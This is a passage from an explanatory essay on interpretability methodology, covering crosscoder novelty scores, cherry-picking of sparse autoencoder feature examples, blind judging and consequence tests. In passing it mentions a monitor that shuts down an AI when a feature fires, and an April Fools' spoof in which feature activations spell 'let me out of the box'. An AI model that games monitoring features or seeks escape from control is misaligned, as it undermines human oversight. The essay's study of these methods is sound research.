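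This is an example of the second premise. The language model judges what would be interesting if it were true, without seeing how well any column predicts the outcome, so it favours rules that seem unlikely to work. This is workable in EUREKA because it tests the rules afterwards, but a researcher who picks features in the same way and skips the test could accept findings that are wrong.

Some of the rules held up. Humidity predicted office occupancy with about 85% accuracy, while the obvious predictor, whether the lights were on, reached about 99%. Another rule was that, of two similar papers, the one with a colon in its title tends to get more citations. This was right only 52% of the time, but the test set had about 17,000 examples, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. The rule may surprise many readers, but it wasn't new to the field, since Dougherty and Horne had already cited research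 linking citations to colons in titles.

The paper also defends interesting patterns that are coincidental, such as the correlation between how many films Nicolas Cage appears in and how many people drown in swimming pools. That is reasonable if the aim is to entertain or suggest ideas, but it would be a poor standard for claims about how a network works.

### "New in this model" as a measure

Developers make a chat model by giving a base model, which only continues text, further training in conversation. To find out what this training adds, researchers can use a crosscoder, a type of SAE with one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single firing strength but two directions, one for each model. If L_chat and L_base are the lengths of these directions, then

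novelty score = ½ · [1 + (L_chat − L_base) / max(L_chat, L_base)]

A score of 1 means the feature has no direction in the base model, so it appears to be new. A score of 0.5 means the feature's directions in the two models are equally long, and 0 means the feature appears only in the base model. The score is an objective interestingness measure that ranks features by novelty, with the base model taking the place of a person's existing knowledge.

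In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this score on the base and chat versions of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The scores fell into three distinct groups, for features in the base model, the chat model or both. In the standard crosscoder, 3,176 features scored at least 0.9 and so counted as "chat-only", but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

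The error comes from the training loss, which adds a penalty proportional to firing strength × (L_base + L_chat). This penalty can create false novelty in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's. If the firing strength is 1 and the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length, training picks the length L for each model that minimizes (contribution − L)² + 0.8·L. That length is the contribution minus 0.4, which is 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The novelty score is therefore 1, although the true contributions would give 0.8, which is below the threshold for "chat-only".

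The second is decoupling. When a shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models fires with strength 1, its penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The training objective therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if the model learns separate features instead, an old concept looks new. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features with identical directions.

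To detect both problems, they measured how well each feature's chat direction explained the base model's activations, as a ratio to how well it explained the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They computed the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which reveals shrinkage, and for the part it reconstructed, which reveals decoupling.

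Minder and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features and doesn't penalize length. Most of its chat-only features passed both checks. They then tested whether the scores identified features that affect behavior. They added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the output with the chat model's normal output.

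Among the 3,176 features with the highest novelty scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap between the two models over the first few words of an answer, while the lower-scoring half closed only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the standard crosscoder's features by the new ratios instead brought its results close to those of the BatchTopK crosscoder. The standard crosscoder therefore did contain useful features, but they couldn't be identified by their novelty scores.

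More data would not have fixed this error, because it came from the loss, not from chance. Such errors do more harm when the prior is low. Earlier research suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has, so new features should be rare. If 2% of features were new, and a score flagged 90% of them but also 5% of the rest, only 27% of the flagged features would be new.

The improved method still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to fire in different situations. A concept that is new relative to the base model may also be familiar to people. For example, some of the chat-only features respond to harmful requests or to false statements by the user, which anyone who has used a chatbot might expect.

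A less obvious result was that 40% of the chat-only features fire mostly on the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Minder and colleagues checked this without using the crosscoder, by replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone. This closed the gap at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features had.

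## Cherry-picking in the choice and reporting of examples

Researchers cherry-pick when they report favourable cases without saying how they chose them or how many others they examined. This affects the evidence readers see, whereas a preference for surprise affects which claims researchers report. Cherry-picking can happen without dishonesty, for example when someone clicks through a dictionary until a feature looks clear and never counts the unclear ones. Choosing examples isn't always cherry-picking. No paper can print a million features, and readers who know how the authors chose ten of them can take that into account.

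Researchers make such choices at three levels.

| What they choose | A favourable choice | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs shown for a feature | The texts on which it fires most strongly | What it does on other texts |
| Features shown | The ones that are easiest to explain | What a typical feature looks like |
| Prompts and methods reported | The ones that gave a clear result | How often the method fails |

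### The best of many

Suppose that one feature in 1,000 has top-activating examples that look coherent purely by chance. The probability that a search of 5,000 features finds at least one of these is

1 − 0.999^5,000 = 99.3%

On average the search finds five such coincidences, and the chance of finding at least four, enough to fill a figure, is nearly three in four. A reader who sees one of them and assumes that the researcher looked at nothing else would put the chance of such a coincidence at 0.1%. Multiple-testing corrections can account for the search only if the researcher reports its size, and researchers who cherry-pick don't report it.

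The true rate of chance coherence may be much higher than one in 1,000. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave annotators 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing it was random. Both saw a pattern in four sets (14%), and only one did in another 11, so a single annotator found a pattern in a random set about a third of the time. At that rate, someone working alone would have a 99% chance of finding a pattern in at least one of a dozen random sets. If two people had to agree, it would take about 30 sets.

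Some of these patterns may have been real, since each collection of text favours certain topics, but they were unrelated to any neuron. They were also weaker than the patterns in neurons' top examples, covering on average about five of the ten sentences instead of seven.

### Which inputs readers see

The main experiment in that study tested the practice of interpreting a neuron from its top-activating examples. Neuron 221 in BERT's last layer seemed easy to interpret. In questions from Quora, its top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they described events and began with a date, and in novels, they described someone taking out an object.

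This was typical, as neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four data sets. Both annotators saw a pattern about as often for randomly chosen directions (82% of sets) as for neurons (80%).

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by noting that BERT places similar sentences close together and each data set in its own region. The sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore often neighbours, and so similar to each other, but they differ from one data set to the next. Not every pattern was an illusion. Some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction in all four data sets, and this happened far more often than chance would produce. The study predates the use of SAEs on large language models, so its percentages don't carry over to today's features, but its advice to check a label on several data sets still applies.

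By 2023, one project had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and had scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 labels drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with the best scores. For each label, they had another language model write phrases that fit it and checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also checked whether phrases that made the neuron fire fit the label.

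The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday. Only 50% of the phrases that made the neurons fire fit their labels. The audit also found little or no evidence that the neurons influenced the model's output in the way their labels implied.

These labels had scored well because the score used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest firings and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000", so the label predicts them perfectly. If 1% of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is only about 5%. The label would usually get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't fire on "2001". GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are old models now, and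 newer ones write better labels, but the test would still contain almost no passages on which a label could fail.

An SAE feature can have the same problem. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating examples and had it write ten similar texts. They did not give the model a label for the feature, so a vague label could not be the cause of low sensitivity.

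They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of one million for Gemma 2. Of the 1,347 tested features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. The failures seem to be genuine. Annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples and called 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for texts that had activated the feature.

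Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 6% is a small minority. The share in the whole dictionary could be higher, since they excluded 79% of the sampled features, which either fired too rarely or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, as when the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short".

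A feature can also fire on many texts that don't fit its label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Their most famous feature fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

They also had a language model rate how well about 1,000 of the feature's firings fit the label. Strong firings fit very well and weak ones less so. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, points out that the median firing was rated irrelevant to the bridge. Its author estimates from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the firings.

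The online browser for these features includes weaker firings, but it samples evenly across ranges of strength. Readers see about as many examples from the strongest range as from the weakest, even though most firings are weak.

One reply to the post was that firings should count in proportion to their strength, because strong ones affect the model's output more. For example, if 10% of a feature's firings are about the bridge, and these are on average ten times as strong as the rest, they account for 53% of its total activation.

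The figure that matters depends on how the feature is used. If a feature is raised to ten times its maximum, only its meaning at high strength matters. But the post also gives the example of a monitor that shuts down an AI when a "code error" feature fires. The monitor will raise many false alarms if it reacts to every firing, and will miss some errors if it reacts only to strong ones.

### Which features readers see

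Templeton and colleagues could choose examples from dictionaries of about one million, four million and 34 million features. They began with four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They said they chose these for their straightforward interpretations and that the four were not representative.

To find features on other subjects, such as deception or biological weapons, the researchers mostly wrote prompts about the subject and looked at which features fired. Sometimes they kept only the features that fired on a whole set of prompts and not on a contrasting set. This is an efficient way to search, but about 12 million features in the largest dictionary fired at least once in a large sample of text, so a prompt on almost any subject is likely to activate something related. The researchers warned against reading much into the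 existence of such features, since a model trained on human writing has seen many stories of betrayal.

They also examined random samples. A language model labelled 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the labels to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. The online browser offered 1,000 random features from each dictionary. The sample of 100 is good evidence that a typical feature is easier to label than a typical neuron. It's weaker evidence that typical features reflect something the model learned, because features from randomized networks can also have good label scores.

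Critics objected that the paper relied on illustrative examples and didn't show that SAEs beat simpler methods at useful tasks. They wanted a test of whether SAE features could produce a list of changes to a model's behavior chosen in advance. Defenders replied that it was important to learn whether the method worked on a large model at all, and that outsiders couldn't test this but could run the other tests.

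The paper's one comparison with a simpler method favours SAE features, but the choice of cases makes it weak evidence. The researchers took seven cases in which steering, meaning artificially raising or lowering a feature, had changed the model's output as intended. For each case, they then built an alternative steering direction from the few prompts used to find the feature. These directions worked in only two of the seven cases. But because the researchers had picked cases in which feature steering worked, the comparison could not have favoured the simpler method. They describe the comparison as qualitative and accept that other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

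*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a different worry, that an SAE may not reliably find the features one cares about. Anthropic's paper lists 22 safety-related features for its smallest dictionary, and by the post's count, only seven of them have counterparts in the list for the largest. A commenter replied that the lists were not exhaustive, and bet at 80% confidence that a search of the full dictionary would find some of the missing ones. The reply is convincing, because a comparison of two hand-picked lists depends on how people picked them as well as on what the dictionaries contain. Studies that match features by their directions are better evidence that dictionaries differ.

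Researchers were aware of the selection problem. On April Fools' Day 2024, seven weeks before this paper, some of them published a spoof study of SAE features. They claimed that features that seem uninterpretable often turn out to be interpretable after the display is tweaked. One feature's activations spelled out "let me out of the box" in Morse code. The spoof isn't evidence of how common the habit was, but they clearly expected readers to recognize it.

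Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded with the basic ones. A coffee feature activated on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

They then looked at other features and found several failures:

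- A feature labelled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", and so also on "coffin". When they suppressed it, a sentence about a funeral mentioned a casket instead.
- A feature for Morocco responds to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature labelled as discussion of climate change fires on about 97% of all tokens.
- Five features in one layer have labels about coffee, and the labels don't reveal how they differ. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture. In only two of the five groups did the matching feature respond most strongly, and chance alone would produce one.

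Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They selected the failures they report, just as Anthropic selected its successes, so the study can't show what share of labels is wrong. It also tested a different model from Anthropic's, with different SAEs and labels. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern where safety depends on the method. That is right if a system would rely on a label that nobody had tested further, but it is a weaker objection to using labels as first guesses.

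### Which prompts and settings readers see

The choice of prompts can make a method look more dependable than it is. Templeton and colleagues asked their model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which looks like a chain of reasoning. They call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". They report that on some other prompts the most important features concerned only the words of the question or the answer, but they don't say how many prompts.

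Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a rough success rate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more interpretable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to draw graphs of which features influence which. For example, when the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which together with features for capitals lead to "Austin". The graph is only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

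"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It describes its case studies as successes and as a biased sample.

This figure should change what a reader expects on a new prompt. Suppose a paper presents ten successful cases and mentions no failures. A reader who took these for a fair sample and had no other information would expect the next prompt to work with a probability of 11/12, or 92%, by a standard rule for estimating a rate from a few trials. Given the disclosed rate, the reader would expect 25% and infer that there were about 30 failures for the ten successes. The evidence for the Dallas case is just as strong as before, because it rests on what happened when the researchers changed the features.

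Lindsey and colleagues say that the success rate is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own choice of prompts and view of what counts as satisfying. It also gives no information about what happens inside the model on the other three quarters of prompts. Even if every successful graph had shown multi-step reasoning, the share of all prompts that involve it could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

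Cherry-picking is a risk with the rhyming example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model". In one poem, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ends in that word, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The paper reports features for planned words in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the tools missed the features.

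The researchers tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing each case, which protects against chance in the same way as hold-out evaluation. But some of these experiments could hardly have failed, because the technique holds part of the network fixed during an intervention, and this guarantees that certain effects on other features will agree with the graph. The researchers therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's output.

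Researchers who experiment on features also have to choose a strength. Templeton and colleagues found that the strength needed for an interesting effect varied from feature to feature, and typically tried values from −10 to 10 times the feature's maximum. Trying more strengths makes an accidental match more likely. If each of ten strengths had an independent 5% chance of producing a fitting output by accident, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. When Ronge and colleagues raised a tennis feature slightly, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting produced tennis. If they had reported only the stronger setting, their control of the model would have looked more precise than it was.

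### When one good example is enough

Both Anthropic papers defend their choice of examples by saying they want to show that something exists. One real case is enough for that, but a longer search is more likely to turn up a case that only looks real. If one feature in a million looked perfectly coherent by accident, a dictionary with 12 million working features would contain about 12 of them. Coherent top examples alone are therefore weak evidence, even for a claim of existence.

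The Golden Gate Bridge feature has better support. It is the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", so one English phrase is enough to find it. The researchers also ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several other languages, after removing any English in brackets, and the same feature had the highest average activation every time. An accidental pattern in English text would be very unlikely to produce this result.

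Most other claims about features need more than an example.

| Claim | Is one good example enough? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: some features are interpretable | Yes, if it passes a test that played no part in choosing it | A successful test on new inputs |
| Typicality: most features are interpretable | No | Results for a random sample of features |
| Coverage: the dictionary has a feature for every concept of some kind | No | The share found from a list fixed in advance |
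| Reliability: the feature fires when the concept is present, and only then | No | Error rates in both directions on new text |

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage properly in one case, the London boroughs. Their model could name every borough, but in their largest dictionary they found features for only about 60% of them. A reader shown only well-chosen borough features could easily have assumed that every borough had one.

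The wording of a claim can blur these distinctions. One of the paper's main results is that "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This is true if it means that some features are interpretable, but many readers will take it to mean that most are. The paper includes clear caveats elsewhere, but people are more likely to repeat this sentence.

The defence also works for negative claims, with the same limits. The coffin example alone refutes the claim that every label is accurate, but hundreds of such examples would not show that most labels are wrong unless someone also reported how many labels they had checked.

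## Ways to formalize and check a judgment of interest

Interpretability has an advantage over most data mining because researchers can intervene on a network as well as observe it. They can therefore run a consequence test on a finding, which is a separate test of something that should be true if the finding is true.

### Enriched features under ablation

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines how often a feature strongly associated with a concept also affects the model's predictions about that concept. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M. They split text from Wikipedia, using 60% to train the SAEs, 20% to assign each feature a concept, and 20% to test the features' effects.

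Each concept was a single token, the one whose frequency rose by the largest factor directly after the feature fired. This factor is called the enrichment, or lift. Because lift favours rare items, the researchers considered only tokens that occurred at least 60 times in the second part of the text. (In their first attempt, the top features had tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times.) They then kept the 150 most enriched features from each layer, 600 in all.

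To test a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activations, which is a form of ablation. They measured how much this increased the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token:

S = (increase in loss where the concept comes next − increase elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

A feature had support if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss increased where the concept came next. For each selected feature, the researchers also tested three controls on that feature's concept. The controls came from the same layer and fired about as often and as strongly as the selected feature, but had other concepts.

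For 191 of the 600 features, the concept was too rare in the third part of the text to test. Of these, 118 shared one concept, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Another four features had no suitable control, which left 405.

| Layer | Features tested | Features with support | Matched controls with support | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
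| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | |

The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points, so enrichment clearly carries information about a feature's effects. The 0.5% rate for controls makes the result look slightly better than it is, because a set of three controls counted only if at least two passed. With one control per feature, the rate is 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance, and the difference is still very large.

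But more than half of the strongly enriched features had no support. Support was only slightly more common among the highest-ranked features, at 55% for the ten most enriched per layer and 45% for all 150. All 16 of the study's null features, such as random directions, fell below the enrichment threshold, so a measure can pass that check and still accept many features whose effects nobody can confirm. The check was easy to pass, though, because no null feature had an enrichment above 1.2 and the threshold was 4.

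The unsupported features may still have effects that the test missed. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers built positive controls, which are directions that should affect the prediction of the concept token because they follow its gradient (how much the output changes for a very small change in each activation). The test detected 90% of these controls in the two Pythia-160M layers. In the two larger-model layers, the controls failed because removing them often harmed other predictions more than predictions of the concept, in 93% of cases at layer 8. The researchers therefore could not use them to tell whether the test worked in those layers.

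In the two layers with valid controls, 40% of the features had support, and none of the matched controls did. If the test also missed 10% of the features with real effects, the true share would be about 44%. It could be higher, because an ordinary feature probably has a weaker effect than a direction built to have one, and the test is more likely to miss weaker effects.

A second test checked whether switching a feature on where it was normally inactive helped the model predict the concept. Of the 405 features, 65% passed, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. In total, 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The activation test had no matched controls, so nobody knows how many unrelated features would pass it.

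The researchers had fixed their plan on 1 September 2026 and promised to withdraw the claim if the interval for the difference included zero. Their first run gave 46% for the selected features and 7% for the controls. They then made seven changes, all of which they list, including the three-way split and the narrower form of ablation. Most of the changes make the test stricter or cleaner, and the difference is large in both versions, but the researchers revised the analysis behind the final percentages after seeing a result.

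### Why observation does not settle the effect of an intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why an association between a unit and an output can fail to predict the effect of changing the unit. Suppose two units in a network have the same value on all text, x₁ = x₂, and the output is F = x₂. Raising x₁ alone does not change the output. But in the text, the output is 1 higher whenever x₁ is 1 higher, so a probe fitted to x₁ wrongly predicts that raising x₁ by 1 will raise the output by 1.

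More text would not help. Consider the whole family of networks with

F = x₂ + c·(x₁ − x₂)

The bracket is zero on all natural text, so every value of c produces the same observations. But raising x₁ alone by 1 changes the output by c, which could be any positive or negative number. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally, observations do not determine even the sign of its effect without further assumptions about the network. This applies to any score that uses only observations, including lift and the knockoff statistic that Enkhbayar used.

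Researchers who have the network's weights can compute the gradient. For a small edit,

predicted effect = average over prompts of Σ (change in each activation × gradient for that activation)

Guo and colleagues show that the gap between a probe's prediction and this one has exactly three parts:

- The output may respond along a curve, so the slope across many texts differs from the slope at any one of them.
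- Other activations may rise and fall with the feature, although the edit leaves them alone. The whole gap in the two-unit example comes from this.
- The size of the edit may vary with the network's sensitivity, for example if a feature fires most strongly where the output depends on it most.

They tested the predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

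The probe's 17–35% is below the 50% expected from guessing mostly because the probe read only the last position in the prompt, where many features never fire. It predicted no effect for these features, which counted as a miss. Where both the probe and the gradient predicted more than a negligible effect, their signs agreed for 54% of features in GPT-2 and up to 85% in Llama. Probes that averaged over all positions could detect nearly every edit, but their sign still differed from the gradient's for 16–54% of features.

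In one example, switching off the feature with the highest discovery score had much less effect than switching off the one ranked 23rd. Gemma 2 9B originally gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature raised this to 35.3%, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards, by a rule that required a case favourable to their method, so it does not show how common the problem is.

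The gradient is also limited to describing small changes. When the researchers pushed features by five times their maximum activation, its prediction was off by more than half for most features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature demonstration used ten times the maximum. Anyone making a claim about an intervention that large has to run it. Guo and colleagues accept that discovery scores "remain useful for finding candidate features", and the ablation results for enriched features support this.

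### Judges who don't know which feature is real

An intervention can show that a feature matters to the model's output, but a person still has to decide whether the finding is interesting. That person should not know which answer the researcher hopes for. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed a method for judging plots, named after the police lineup. A judge sees 20 plots, one of the real data and 19 of random data from a null model, and picks the one that looks most different. If the real data contain no structure beyond the null model, the judge has a 1 in 20 chance of picking them, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. If three of five independent judges pick the real plot, the p-value is about 0.001.

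In a lineup, the judge looks at the real data and the decoys with the same tendency to see patterns, so unlike in an ordinary significance test, the judge doesn't have to say in advance what would count as a discovery. Buja and colleagues also suggest measuring that tendency directly, by showing someone mostly random plots and counting the "discoveries". They call this the Rorschach protocol, after the inkblot test. The annotators who found patterns in random sets of sentences about a third of the time were in effect taking such a test.

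Interpretability researchers have used blind judges for some time. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, Transformer Circuits Thread), a blinded annotator scored 412 samples of weak and strong activations from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not guess what a neuron responded to. The annotator was one of the researchers, so a second, outside judge would have strengthened the result.

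*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a task that needs no label. The judge sees five short passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. The human judges, again the researchers themselves, got 65% right on 56 features, where guessing would give 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.85.

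Good decoys are hard to make. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, re-examined a test in which people study images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images, one of them a decoy, also activates it strongly. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one vision model and 53.6% for another, because they could still rule out the decoy.

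The first model looked more interpretable in the original test, scoring 83% to the second model's 80%. But it scored 23 points above its new baseline, while the second model scored 26 points above its own, so the order reverses. Colin and colleagues also found that people were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, a model that ranked near the bottom on interpretability. A judge's confidence therefore can't replace a test with a known chance level.

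Even the way examples are marked can reveal the answer. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the five-passage task on a model of protein structure. The judge was right 48% of the time when the odd one out differed from all the others in its number of marked positions, and 32% of the time otherwise. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) makes the same point about lineups, where it can be difficult to define a null model that matches the real data in everything except the pattern of interest.

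Judges in these studies answered questions about structure or meaning. In a blind test of *interest*, judges would instead say which of several features they would most like to study.

### What a random sample shows

Blind judges can assess only what someone puts in front of them, so the choice of features matters as much as the judging. Suppose a researcher draws 100 features at random and finds that 60 have accurate labels. The 95% interval for the whole dictionary is

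0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

or roughly 50–70%. It hardly matters whether the dictionary has 16,000 features or 34 million. A sample of 400 would halve the width, to about 55–65%.

A random sample with no failures also puts an upper bound on the failure rate, which hand-picked successes can't do, however many there are. If 3% of all labels were wrong, the probability that 100 randomly chosen labels would all be right is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. So if all 100 are right, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

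A random sample is a poor way to find rare features. If one feature in 1,000 responds to deception, a sample of 100 will contain none of them about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore need directed searches as well, and readers can use the random sample to judge how unusual the results of those searches are.

Researchers have to draw the sample before anyone looks at the results. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 128 features from each SAE before computing any of the errors it studied. Colin and colleagues' pilot suggests that when judging time is short, it is better to judge more features than to collect more judgments per feature. Choosing the most informative inputs for human raters can also save time on each feature. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that this reduced the number of inputs raters needed by a factor of about 13.

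### A procedure, and one feature carried through it

The following procedure combines methods from data mining, statistics and interpretability. Each step has been used before, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

1. Write down what you expect, with probabilities, before looking.
2. Score each finding by its information content under those expectations.
3. Subtract whatever earlier findings already imply.
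4. Compare the result with a null model, such as the randomized networks of Heap and colleagues.
5. Choose the findings to pursue, and test them on data that played no part in the choice.
6. Run a consequence test, with matched controls and positive controls.
7. Have blind judges rate the real features among decoys.
8. Publish the number of features examined and the results for a random sample.

Suppose a team has a dictionary of 16,384 features, and one of them seems to fire on chess games. Before looking further, the team writes down a probability of 0.02 that this feature will fire on any given passage about another subject. In the first part of the text, the feature fires on all eight passages about medieval sieges. The information content of this result is 8 × log₂(1/0.02) = 45.2 bits.

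The team had already reported that the feature fires on the word "attack", which occurs in five of the eight passages. Those five passages now add no information, so the other three give 3 × log₂(1/0.02) = 16.9 bits.

For the null model, the team trains SAEs on 19 randomized copies of the network and repeats the search in each, over all features and subjects. The best score in any copy is 12 bits, below 16.9, so the p-value is (1 + 0)/(1 + 19) = 0.05. Because each copy went through the whole search, the p-value already accounts for the number of features and subjects searched.

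The team takes 20 findings to the second part of the text, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The feature fires on 14 of 40 new siege passages that don't contain "attack", and on 2 of 40 passages about other historical subjects. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.0007, so the association is real. But the rate is 35%, compared with 100% in the first part, so a reader who saw only the first eight passages would have badly overestimated the rate.

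For the consequence test, the team predicts that removing the feature will make the model worse at predicting siege vocabulary. On a third part of the text, the loss increases by 0.030 on siege words and by 0.004 on other words. The difference of 0.026 has a standard error of 0.009, so S is 2.9 and the feature passes. None of its three matched controls passes, and the test detects most of the positive controls.

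Five colleagues then each see 20 sets of passages and pick the feature they would most like to study. The 19 decoys come from the randomized networks and have the same firing rate and number of marked tokens as the real feature. Each decoy also combines two subjects, so that the real feature doesn't stand out merely for being odd. Three of the five colleagues pick the real feature, which would happen by chance about once in 900 trials.

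The team can now report that a feature for chess also fires on some passages about sieges and helps the model predict siege vocabulary. The team also reports that it examined 300 features by hand and tested 20 findings, of which seven passed, and it includes label scores for 100 random features. The procedure did not test whether the model has a concept of surrounding an enemy. To test that, the team would need passages about encirclement that involve neither chess nor war.

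### Objections to the procedure

If a high score brings publication, researchers will look for findings that score highly, even if those findings are flawed in other ways. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an extreme example from physics. One standard test of a simplified description of a system is whether it can predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A search that rewarded simplicity and self-prediction would therefore rank this empty description first.

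SAEs have a similar weakness. When Korznikov and colleagues trained them on artificial data with known features, three of four designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

A second test that the search does not optimize gives some protection. In the physics example, the researchers also required the description to preserve certain measurements, which rejected the empty description on all 129 systems. But a consequence test can become a target too. Selecting features by their ablation effects would favour whichever feature changes the output most, which could easily be the feature for "the". This is a good reason to keep several different kinds of test and not combine them into a single number.

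Stated beliefs are a weaker part of the procedure. They are incomplete, and a team can inflate its score by understating what it expected. If the team in the example had given a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.02, the eight siege passages would have scored 80 bits instead of 45. Asking outsiders for forecasts before the results are known would help. If they thought chess and siege passages had much in common and gave a probability of 0.2, the score would be 19 bits. The outsiders would only need to forecast the findings that the team wants to call surprising. Their forecasts would still leave out beliefs that nobody thought to ask about, so the score works better for comparing findings than as an absolute measure of interest.

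Consequence tests also miss real effects. If two features do the same job, removing just one may change nothing. Some of the 100 features that failed under ablation but passed when switched on may be redundant in this way. A failed test therefore means only that no support was found, and readers need the results of the positive controls to know how much weight to give it. Running more kinds of test until one succeeds raises the chance of a false pass.

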